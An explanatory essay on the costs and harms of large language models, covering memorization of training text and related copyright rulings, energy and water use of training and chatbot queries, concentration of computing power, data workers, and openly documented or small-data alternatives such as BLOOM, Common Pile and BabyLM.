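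Better guessing cannot explain why larger models complete more passages. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different text, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases.

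This is strong evidence that size itself contributes to the harm, since the models learned from the same text. It confirms what Bender and colleagues said about memorization in 2021. The trend has exceptions. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that larger multilingual models generally memorized more, but the largest model in one family memorized less than a smaller one. The researchers suspected that the largest model's training had been unstable.

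Carlini and colleagues also found that models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training text, but often reproduced those repeated hundreds of times. Models reproduced more when the prompt contained more of the original, so a model can hold text that ordinary use never reveals. That protects people to some extent, but it makes memorization harder to audit. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a proper audit probably requires the training data, which outsiders usually don't have.

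### How much can a model hold?

A model cannot memorize everything in a modern training set. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on data that included random sequences. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. They found that models like GPT could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives

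8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

The largest model trained in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure for an 8-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this estimate with an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which would give 2 gigabytes for the same model. The earlier estimate was based on stored facts instead of random sequences.

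The capacity can be tiny compared with the training text. A loss of 2.00, the estimate given earlier for a model like GPT-3, means that each token carries on average about 2.9 bits of information that the model can't predict. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens carry about 5.4 terabytes. An 8-billion-parameter model could store less than 0.1% of this, even if it used its whole capacity to do so. GPT-3 had room for about 79 gigabytes, and its 300 billion training tokens carried about 108, so it could in principle have stored most of that information. Training smaller models on more text has greatly reduced the share that a model can memorize.

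Adding parameters while training on the same text therefore makes memorization worse, but adding more varied text without adding parameters can make it rarer. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full and then, as the dataset grows further, memorize less of any one item and rely more on general patterns.

But a small share of a huge collection can still be a lot of text. At the same rate, a 100,000-word novel carries about 48 kilobytes of information, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 75,000 such novels. The space also isn't divided evenly, because models are much more likely to memorize repeated text.

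In 2025, A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, though it had not memorized most of the books they tested. By one of their measures, it had memorized 42% of the Harry Potter novel, while an older Llama model with 65 billion parameters had memorized 4.4%. The two models are almost the same size, so the number of parameters can't explain a tenfold difference. Meta trained the newer model on about ten times as much text, which may have contained more copies of the book or more quotations from it. A larger dataset may therefore increase memorization of a popular book, even though it leaves the model less room for each item on average.

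### What developers can do about it

Removing repeated text is the simplest measure. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that C4 contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. When they removed duplicates before training, their models produced memorized text about a tenth as often. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorized two to five times as much as smaller ones in the same family. The two studies measured memorization differently, but they suggest that choosing the text carefully can matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

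Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't completely prevent memorization. Carlini and colleagues found that models still memorized some passages that occurred only a few times. A program that removes copies of a novel may also miss thousands of web pages that each quote a different paragraph of it.

A stricter method, differential privacy, limits how much any single training example can change the finished model. It can protect a person whose details appear once, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect text that occurs many times. Differential privacy also makes training slower and more expensive and usually produces a worse model, so developers rarely use it.

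Developers can instead limit what a chatbot outputs, using post-training to teach it to decline requests for the text of a novel and filters to block long matches with known works. These measures reduce harm in ordinary use, but they don't necessarily remove the text from the parameters. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could still produce passages from its training data, although it had seemed to memorize much less than base models did. Whether text has been removed or only hidden has since become important in court.

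### Is the model itself a copy?

More than a hundred lawsuits accuse AI companies of infringing copyright, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Most are about the use of copyrighted works in training. Until November 2025, courts paid little attention to whether a finished model contains a copy of what it memorized.

On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that training data can leak out of a language model. The German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the court held that storing the lyrics in the model was an act of reproduction, and that the chatbot's answers were another.

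OpenAI could not rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment allows training under this exception as long as it doesn't lead to memorization. If so, the ruling gives developers a strong reason to remove duplicates but doesn't forbid large models as such.

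The High Court in London reached the opposite result that month. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not infringe Getty Images' copyright because the model didn't store the pictures, as Osler reports. The cases involved different kinds of model and different evidence, so both courts could be right about the facts. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

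The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won most of a case against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to Conventus Law, Suno argued that its model could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six particular songs, and that repeated works are more likely to stay in a model. This fits the research on capacity, because a model with room for a thousandth of its training data can easily contain six hit songs.

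Suno also argued that its model stored only learned patterns and that GEMA had provoked the matching songs by entering the full lyrics. The court pointed out that lyrics do not determine a melody, so if the model reproduced the original tune, the tune must have come from the model. The judges compared this kind of storage to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the song.

The court added that if current technology can't prevent memorization, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This makes the dispute over intrinsic harms a legal matter. Developers can make memorization much rarer, but Carlini's results suggest that removing duplicates won't eliminate it. Under the court's reasoning, developers of many large models might then need licences for the copyrighted works in their training data. The judgment is not final, and Suno can appeal.

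American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it memorized. In 2025 judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, a rule that permits some copying without a licence. The Munich judges said those cases differed from Suno's because the books had not reappeared in the models' output.

Lemley and Cooper think that, under current law, American courts will most likely treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if someone can get the work out easily, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta in the cases about books, though he had no clients when the article appeared. If courts adopt this test, a developer could avoid liability by using post-training to make memorized text hard to get out. Under the Munich court's reasoning, text that remained in the parameters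 would still be a copy, although its owner would find that harder to prove.

A Hungarian publisher's case against Google is the first on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarizes the advice that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He added that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works. His advice does not bind the judges, and he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

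He was more concerned with chatbots that look up news articles while answering. Such a chatbot can freely report the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's rights if it repeats the wording so recognizably that readers no longer need the original. Searching the web can reduce false answers, but it also lets a chatbot copy text it never memorized. Making the model smaller or removing duplicates from its training data would not prevent that.

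## What does scale cost, and who pays?

The critics' best-known figure for the environmental impact of a language model was 88 times too high, but the impact they worried about has grown anyway. A typical chatbot question takes very little electricity, but use has grown so fast that data centres, which run AI along with most other online services, will probably need about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. How much of the burden falls on other people depends on decisions about power supplies, prices and wages as well as on the models' size.

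### The 284 tonnes

Bender and colleagues took two figures from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper put the carbon dioxide emissions for a model and the automated search for its design at 284 tonnes, as much as the average person emits in 57 years. It also put the computing cost of a 0.1 gain in BLEU at $150,000. BLEU scores how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

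Both figures concerned the same Google project. A program had tried about 15,000 designs for a translation model, dropped most of them early, and found an improved one called the Evolved Transformer. Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions of this search without running it. They multiplied the number of training steps in Google's paper by the time each step would take on ordinary graphics chips, the power those chips draw and the average emissions of American electricity, with an allowance for cooling.

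Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, repeated the calculation with Google's own records. Their team included the three researchers who had run the search. To save money, those researchers had tested the designs on a small version of the task, which outsiders had missed. Each correction lowers the estimate:

| What the calculation assumes | Emissions |
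|---|---|
| Strubell and colleagues' estimate | 284 tonnes |
| The smaller model that Google used in the search | 122 tonnes |
| One eighth as much text at each step | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's own chips, data centre and electricity | 3.2 tonnes |

The final figure is what an average person emits in about eight months. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that Google's paper had scattered the necessary details across several sections.

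The $150,000 estimate still holds after the correction. Strubell and colleagues had calculated it separately, from the 32,623 hours the search would take on one of Google's own chips. Patterson and colleagues found almost exactly that number of hours in the records. At $4.50 an hour, the on-demand price of renting such a chip, the search would cost about $147,000.

But besides the 0.1 BLEU gain, the search produced the Evolved Transformer, which could match the older design's accuracy with 25% less energy. Google reused it in a chatbot called Meena, saving about 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted. Patterson and colleagues compared the search to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer, since nobody repeats the design work for every bulb. Newspapers had reported the 284-tonne estimate for the search as the emissions from training a single model.

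The correction removes the critics' most memorable example but does much less to weaken their argument. In the same paper, Patterson and colleagues estimated that a single ordinary training run of GPT-3, a model on Bender's list, took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the exaggerated figure for the search. They assumed average American electricity because they didn't know the mix at the Microsoft data centre that OpenAI used, but the run probably still emitted more than the figure they corrected.

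Their other results support Goldberg's objection that size and efficiency are different things. Google's Switch Transformer has almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it used a seventh of the electricity because each token passes through about 0.1% of them. Emissions also varied five- to tenfold with the place and time of training, even within one company.

Most of Patterson's co-authors worked for Google, including Jeff Dean, who had told staff that the draft of *Stochastic Parrots* ignored gains in efficiency. They had an interest in reporting a low number, but they also had the records. Their paper came out in April 2021, a month after Bender and colleagues published theirs. Both groups wanted researchers to report the energy they use, and this mistake is a good reason to do so.

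Training GPT-3 in 2020 emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a tiny part of the world's emissions and about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would use about 410 gigawatt-hours and emit about 176,000 tonnes on the same chips and electricity. Newer chips need less energy per operation, so a real run of that size would use less energy.

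### What one question uses

Models also use energy after they are trained. Patterson and colleagues cited estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that running finished models made up 80–90% or more of the computing work. Their example supports Bender and colleagues' remark that expensive training is sometimes worthwhile. If training a model takes 10 units of energy and running it takes 90, doubling the training energy lowers the total from 100 to 92 when it cuts the running energy by 20%.

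In May 2025 Google measured how much energy its Gemini chatbot uses to answer a written question. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the median at 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a television for just under nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of this, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, standby machines for surges in requests 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. If Google had counted only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres, the figure would have been 0.10.

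The median question also used 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, about five drops, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. The emissions figure includes a credit for the clean electricity Google buys. Based on the average emissions of the grids that supply its data centres, the total would be about 0.09 grams.

Suppose people ask a billion such questions a day. Over a year this takes

0.24 watt-hours × 1 billion × 365 ≈ 88 gigawatt-hours

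The questions would use as much electricity in six days as GPT-3's training did. Over the year they would also use about 95 million litres of water and cause 11,000 tonnes of emissions, or about 34,000 without credit for clean electricity. Yet their electricity use for the year, 88 gigawatt-hours, would be only about 0.02% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts that total at 485 terawatt-hours.

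The calculation by Elsworth and colleagues excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that connect users to Google. They also reported the median, which energy-intensive uses barely affect. To find it, they ranked Gemini's models by average energy per question and used the average for the model that answered the middle question. According to the IEA, making a video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

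If 1% of the billion daily requests each used 1,000 times the median energy, the yearly total would be about 960 gigawatt-hours, eleven times as much as if every request used the median. The median would still be 0.24 watt-hours. Google's choice of the median is reasonable for telling users how much energy a typical request uses, but multiplying it by the number of requests can badly underestimate the total.

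Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT question in 2025 without explaining what this included. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water for a typical answer, over 170 times Google's figure, from an assessment of its model's whole life cycle. Elsworth and colleagues found that two measurements of the same Llama model differed sixfold because they used different methods. Companies could agree on one method, but until they do, a low figure from one company isn't good evidence that its models are more efficient.

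### Does efficiency reduce the total?

Google cut the energy used to answer its median question 33-fold in the year before its measurement. Better models accounted for a factor of about 23, and keeping machines busier accounted for most of the rest. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy.

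In 2021 there was good evidence from the past for trusting in efficiency. Patterson and colleagues cited a study which found that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy than in 2010, although their computing capacity had grown by 550%. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and several of the same co-authors calculated that using the best available model, chips and data centre could reduce the emissions of one training task 65-fold within two years.

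Data centres' electricity use has since grown much faster. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, it rose 17% in 2025, and about 50% in AI-focused data centres, while the world's total electricity demand rose 3%. The IEA now projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its *Energy demand from AI* had projected almost the same amount, 945, a year earlier. That report also gave three alternative cases because nobody knows how fast uptake and efficiency will grow.

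These totals show that falling energy use per task has not been enough to stop total consumption from rising. They don't refute the 2022 forecast, because it covered only training, while the totals also include other data-centre work such as storing photographs and streaming films.

Critics often explain this as rebound. When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Patterson and colleagues wrote in a footnote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and so increase energy use, but they considered this "a better risk than to continue using inefficient models".

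If the energy per task fell tenfold in a year while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, they would be doing 15 times as many tasks, assuming the same mix of work. The IEA reports that the major providers' active users tripled in a year, so each user would account for about five times as many tasks as before. But the mix has changed, and some of the growth comes from people giving models longer and harder work.

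Some of this growth has causes other than rebound. A programmer may start using an agent because it has become good enough to write software, and would have done so even if it were no more efficient than last year. Researchers can't measure rebound from the IEA's totals, because they would need to know how much use would have grown without the efficiency gains. Some of the efficiency also depends on large models, because Google uses them to train its smaller, cheaper ones. The 0.24 watt-hour figure doesn't include the energy spent on those larger models.

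Supporters of efficiency can reply that the same use would have taken far more electricity with less efficient models. This is a good argument for efficient models, but it doesn't resolve a critic's worry about total emissions. Those can still rise if use grows faster than efficiency, just as total harm can rise while the harm rate falls.

The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity supply. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 3% of the world's final energy use by then if enough organizations adopted them, which hasn't happened yet. Much of that saving would not need a language model. Economic growth from AI, however, could increase energy demand by 1–4%. Either effect could be larger than the data centres' own consumption.

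### Near the data centre

A data centre that uses a tiny share of the world's electricity can still be a very large customer for the local grid. By 2027 a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Britain illustrates the planning problem. The IET, a British engineering institution, reports in *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* that 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Companies won't build all of them, but grid operators still have to decide which power lines and power stations to build, often years before they know which data centres will open.

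When a data centre uses less power than it requested, other customers can end up paying for the unused capacity. For example, a utility might spend $500 million to connect a company that asks for 500 megawatts, expecting to recover $1 million for each megawatt the company uses. If the company uses only 250 megawatts, $250 million remains unrecovered. Unless the contract makes the company pay it, the utility will try to recover it from households and other businesses. The IEA warns that data centres often ask for larger connections than they need at first, because they fill up with servers gradually.

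A data centre can lower electricity prices for everyone in a region with spare power stations, because a large and steady customer spreads the stations' fixed costs over more electricity. The IEA leaves governments to decide how to divide the costs, but suggests tariffs that charge data centres fairly for the upgrades they cause, and faster connections for companies that agree to reduce their demand when the grid is under strain.

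The source of the electricity matters too. Bender and colleagues argued that even renewable energy has environmental costs, and that data centres take it from other possible users. Patterson and colleagues called it a fallacy that the supply of renewable energy is fixed, because Google's long-term contracts help pay for new wind and solar farms. Such contracts can add supply, but companies in a hurry may not wait for it. In the United States, some developers are building gas-fired power stations on site because grid connections take too long. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA thinks such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. The neighbours get a larger power station than they might expect, because a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.

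Water use also has local effects. Evaporating water cools machines with less electricity than air cooling does, so a company can lower its emissions by using more of a town's water. Google says its new data centres in places with severe water shortages will normally use air cooling. Its figure of five drops of water per question is an average over all its sites, so the residents of any one town can't use it to work out how much Google takes from their supply.

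### Who can afford to train a model?

In 2019, $150,000 of computing for one experiment seemed extravagant. The IEA reports that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and expects this to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) points out that these five companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. The companies can no longer pay for all of this investment from their own funds, so lenders and investors share the risk that the data centres won't earn enough.

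The cost of a model's final training run understates the cost of competing. Strubell and colleagues examined the full records of one academic language project. Training the finished model once would have cost between $52 and $175 on rented computers. Developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months, which would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. A university that could afford to repeat the final training run might still be unable to afford the research that led to it.

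The final run is out of reach for most universities as well. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 would have taken 10,000 graphics chips about 15 days. A run of 10^26 operations would have taken the same chips almost 13 years. In 2021 Google was offering outside researchers free access to machines that could together perform 5 × 10^17 operations a second. Even with all of them, one team would have needed over six years for a run of that size.

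Strubell and colleagues warned of a "rich get richer" cycle, in which well-funded groups get the best results and then more funding, while people with good ideas but too little computing power work on something else. Patterson and colleagues agreed that expensive training excludes many researchers. But they defended the small number of cloud companies by pointing out that only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, too, and that those firms compete and sell to everyone. Competition may well keep the price of computing down, but it doesn't give customers a say in what the largest models learn or which products their owners build.

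Gebru suspects that this control is the goal. In her interview with Duran, she argued that when AI's wealthy backers promise utopia and warn of apocalypse, they are really saying that they should be in charge. She linked the talk of danger to companies' plans to sell shares and win defence contracts. Her account may explain some executives' behaviour, but it can't show that the warnings are false. Some people who give these warnings also want limits that would cost the companies money.

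Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, weaken the charge of concentration. A university that could never have trained Meta's Llama can run it, study its internals and train it further. This largely answers Weidinger and colleagues' complaint that few outsiders get access to a raw model. But Meta keeps most of the power to decide what the model will be. It chose the training text, which it hasn't published, and it alone decides whether to release the next version.

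Spreading use across many small organizations can also use more energy, because a large company can process many people's questions together and keep its chips busy, which a small organization with few users cannot. Patterson and colleagues estimated that cloud data centres were 1.4 to 2 times as energy-efficient as typical ones.

Strubell and colleagues proposed government-funded computing centres for all academic researchers as a way to share access without losing this advantage. They estimated that buying the hardware for the project they studied would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the price of renting it. Other projects could then have used the same machines. Bender and colleagues repeated the recommendation. Such a centre would help universities do research of that size, but it would need a much larger budget to let them train a competitor to the leading models.

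### The people who prepare the data

Besides computers and electricity, developers need people to label data and to do the writing and ranking that post-training depends on, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. In 2026 Bender said the main omission from *Stochastic Parrots* was the treatment of data workers.

Bender has tried to make up for it since. In March, she interviewed Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2026), the podcast she presents with Alex Hanna of Gebru's research institute. McIntyre had investigated the experiences of gig workers in East Africa who label data for the company Appen. The show notes to Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025) describe another project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers lead research into their own workplaces. This method can uncover conditions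 that a company's own reports leave out, though the workers who volunteer may not be typical.

Building a model with more parameters does not in itself require treating these workers worse. Solaiman and Dennison used the same 80 written answers to correct models of very different sizes. A company that sells one model for many languages and tasks may need more people to check it, but it can decide what to pay them. Suppose it needs 10 million judgements that take three minutes each, or 500,000 hours of work. Paying everyone $10 an hour more would cost $5 million, less than 0.001 per cent of what the five largest investors are expected to spend in 2026, so the cost of fair wages is a poor reason to pay data workers badly.

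This makes the harm institutional in the sense set out earlier. It also complicates the optimists' case. They rely on post-training to make large models safer, and post-training has relied on these workers, some of whom read abusive text so that users won't have to. A full account of the benefits of post-training would include its effects on these workers.

### Do the people who pay also benefit?

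Besides people in the Maldives and Sudan, Bender and colleagues were concerned about poor and minority communities in rich countries, which are more exposed to pollution. They argued that most language technology serves people who are already well off. For example, to benefit from a voice assistant, a person must be able to afford the device and speak a language variety it recognizes.

Patterson and colleagues answered with the example of GShard, a Google translation model with about 600 billion parameters. It learned to translate 100 languages into English and scored 13.5 BLEU higher on average than separate models for each language. The gains were largest for languages with little text, such as Yoruba, because the model could apply what it had learned from the others. Training it emitted only 4.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. This is strong evidence that large models can help more than just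 speakers of English and other widely written languages. But GShard used far less energy than GPT-3, so it does not justify every large model, and translation into English is only part of what a Yoruba speaker might want.

The economic gains look less evenly shared. The IEA expects growth from AI to be strongest in rich countries and in knowledge-based services, although developing countries should gain too. Even in rich countries, workers may not receive much of it. Techtonic's notes quote a May 2025 news report on a study of 25,000 workers, in which people who used AI saved 3% of their time on average. Only 3–7% of that gain reached their pay, which would mean a rise of about 0.1–0.2%. Today's models can do much more, so the time saved has probably grown, but that doesn't show whether employers now pass on a larger share.

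Gebru recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. By her account, he replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Someone who reasons this way can easily neglect a flood that ruins one country. But an AI catastrophe would kill the poor too, so concern for them is also a reason to take that danger seriously.

The IEA expects data centres to cause 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035, about 1% of what the world emitted in 2018. People in Sudan and the Maldives will bear part of the harm from every tonne, whether or not they ever use a chatbot, although nobody can trace a particular flood in Sudan to these emissions and stopping all AI would not protect the Maldives. Cleaner electricity would reduce the harm, and a good model for Sudanese Arabic would give people in Sudan more of the benefits, but neither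 would do both.

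## What did the critics propose instead, and how has it fared?

Researchers have followed much of the critics' advice since 2021, with mixed results. They have built large text collections that outsiders can search, others that contain only openly licensed works, and small models that learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears. None of these models can replace the leading ones, and many small models were trained partly on the output of a larger one. Companies heeded the critics' warning about machines that imitate people least of all.

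Most of the advice concerns what to do before training a model. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the financial and environmental costs first, and to judge methods by their efficiency as well as their accuracy. They cited a survey of papers from three conferences in 2018 and 2019, in which most papers claimed better accuracy as their only main contribution and none focused on efficiency. They also repeated a request that researchers report how long training takes and how much the results depend on the settings, so that others can tell how many trial runs they would need.

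The critics pointed to teachers who use oral histories, because written records overrepresent colonial views, as an example to follow when choosing training text. They said a model's documentation should explain why the developers chose each source, what the model is suitable for and whom its errors could hurt.

The critics also recommended two planning methods. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and works backwards to the causes. Value sensitive design is a set of techniques for finding out who will use a technology, who else it will affect and what those people care about. Both work best early, before researchers become too committed to an idea to change it.

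### A pre-mortem for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to translate the instructions that patients take home into ten languages. The project leader asks the staff to imagine that a year has passed and the project has gone badly wrong, and to write down why. They might answer:

- The English said "take once daily". The model left "once" in the Spanish version, where it means eleven.
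- The translations read so smoothly that nurses stopped showing them to interpreters.
- Nobody on the team spoke Somali, so nobody noticed that the Somali translations were much worse than the Spanish ones.
- A leaflet in the family's own language told relatives about a diagnosis that the patient had kept from them.

Each answer suggests a change. Professional translators could write the sentences about doses, leaving the software to fill in only the numbers. The hospital could hold back the Somali version until Somali speakers have tested it. It could also ask patients what they want in print.

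The team might also find a simpler plan. If 500 standard sentences cover most instructions, the hospital needs 5,000 translations for ten languages, which would cost $50,000 at $10 each. The hospital would then need a model only for unusual cases, and an interpreter could check those.

Value sensitive design helps developers decide whom to consult. Nurses and patients use the leaflets directly, but the project also affects relatives and the interpreters who might lose work. These people can want different things. A nurse may care most about speed and a patient about privacy.

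A pre-mortem lists possible failures without showing how likely they are. It can also make a new system look worse than the old one because nobody examines the old one in the same way. If patients currently go home with English leaflets they cannot read, the team should list the harms of that too. The method is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people will use in ways its developers did not foresee. Bender and colleagues accepted this but thought studying the likely uses would still reveal some of the risks.

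### Documented text at GPT-3's scale

BigScience, an international research collaboration, tried to follow the critics' advice about data while building a model as large as GPT-3. Two of the four critics, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, took part. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model has 176 billion parameters, and its training text, called ROOTS, combines 498 datasets in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

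ROOTS comes to 1.61 terabytes, nearly three times the 570 gigabytes of filtered web text behind GPT-3. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a tool the collaboration built that lets anyone examine the sources and comment on them, although access to the full text remains restricted. The amount of text that developers can document therefore depends partly on how many people they involve. But *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) acknowledges that a significant part of ROOTS came from a web crawl rather than from sources people chose.

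In English, BLOOM did about as well as the original GPT-3 but worse than newer models. That was respectable for a model whose training was divided among so many languages, but it gave companies little commercial reason to copy the method.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has come closer to matching the leading models of similar size. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) shows Ai2's best reasoning model performing close to Qwen 3, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, despite being trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Since the two models are about the same size, the initial training also took about a sixth of the compute. In its announcement, also titled *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises that users can trace the model's behaviour back to its training data, which is far more than the disclosure laws in Europe and California require.

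Ai2 released an earlier collection, Dolma, under an open licence, but that licence covers only the collection as a whole. Individual writers keep the copyright in their documents. A journalist could search Dolma and find articles of hers that she never gave permission to include.

### Text that anyone may use

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could train a good model using only openly licensed or out-of-copyright text. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, software, old books and transcripts of more than a million videos.

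People often repost copyrighted material under a free licence they have no right to grant, so Kandpal and colleagues left out several well-known datasets. To find usable web pages, they searched 52 releases of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 sites with the most text by hand and kept only those whose licence covered everything on the site. They also excluded text written by language models trained on unlicensed works, because its legal status is unclear.

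They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming and science questions, and weaker at everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suspect it was weaker there because their collection contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

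This is strong evidence that developers did not need unlicensed text to match the small models of 2023. But Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. Its training took about 41 times as much compute, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the two datasets. The gap still matters to customers, who choose between finished models regardless of how much compute went into training them.

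Comma's developers could not close the gap just by training for longer. To reach 2 trillion tokens, they had to train on the same mixture about twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times. Such heavy repetition usually brings diminishing returns.

Openly licensed text also has its own slant. The collection is mostly English, and patents are its second-largest source. Many of its books date from before 1929 and can reflect the attitudes of that time. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out abusive passages, but such a filter will miss defences of empire that are politely worded. They also acknowledge that people who chose an open licence did not necessarily have AI training in mind.

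### Learning from as little text as a child

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while companies train language models on trillions. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the first contest drew 162 models, and that the best scored higher overall than Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 2 trillion tokens.

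| Test | Weight in overall score | Best BabyLM model | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | 50%, with the next test | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Extra grammar test on dialogue and questions | 50%, with the previous test | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Understanding tasks, such as spotting paraphrases | 30% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Preferring grammatical rules to superficial clues | 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
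| Overall | | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The small model came out ahead of Llama 2, but it would have come out behind without the test of whether a model learns grammatical rules or superficial clues. In that test, researchers train a model on examples that fit two explanations. For instance, every sentence labeled "yes" might contain both an adjective and the word "the". The researchers then use new sentences to find out which of the two the model learned to look for.

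The comparison favoured the small models in other ways. The organizers removed questions containing words that were rare in the BabyLM text. On the understanding tasks, they trained the small models further for each task but gave Llama 2 only examples in its prompt. Still, it is remarkable that a model could learn English grammar this well from so little text, and the result counts against the idea that models need trillions of words.

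Using less text does not necessarily save energy. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that one of the strongest BabyLM models went through its text 1,500 times and needed about as many hours on graphics chips as the original BERT. In 2024, BabyLM entries that used more compute tended to score higher. Since 2025 the organizers have limited entrants to about ten passes, partly because children do not hear everything hundreds of times and partly to help teams with less money (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

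A collection this small is easier to document. At 250 words a minute, ten people working full time could read 100 million words in about four months. But a collection small enough to read can still contain abusive language. Trhlik and colleagues used a program to label abusive sentences and found that they made up 3.12% of the BabyLM text, compared with 0.95% of a collection like the one Google used for BERT. The text meant to resemble a child's experience contained racist and sexualized language.

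This supports Goldberg's argument that small models can learn from bad text too. It also shows an advantage of working at small scale, because the organizers could release a cleaned version and anyone could retrain a model on it. Trhlik and colleagues could test changes to the training text in about 30 hours on graphics chips, compared with more than 500 for BERT. In one experiment, they added a gender-reversed copy of each sentence containing a gendered word. The model learned some parts of the language more slowly at first, but ended up with nearly the same ability and less bias.

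But in their comparison of existing models, those that did better on tests of ability also tended to be more biased. The correlation was 0.83 among nine BabyLM models and 0.75 among 16 standard models. So even when models learn from less text, better predictors still tend to pick up more of the prejudice in it.

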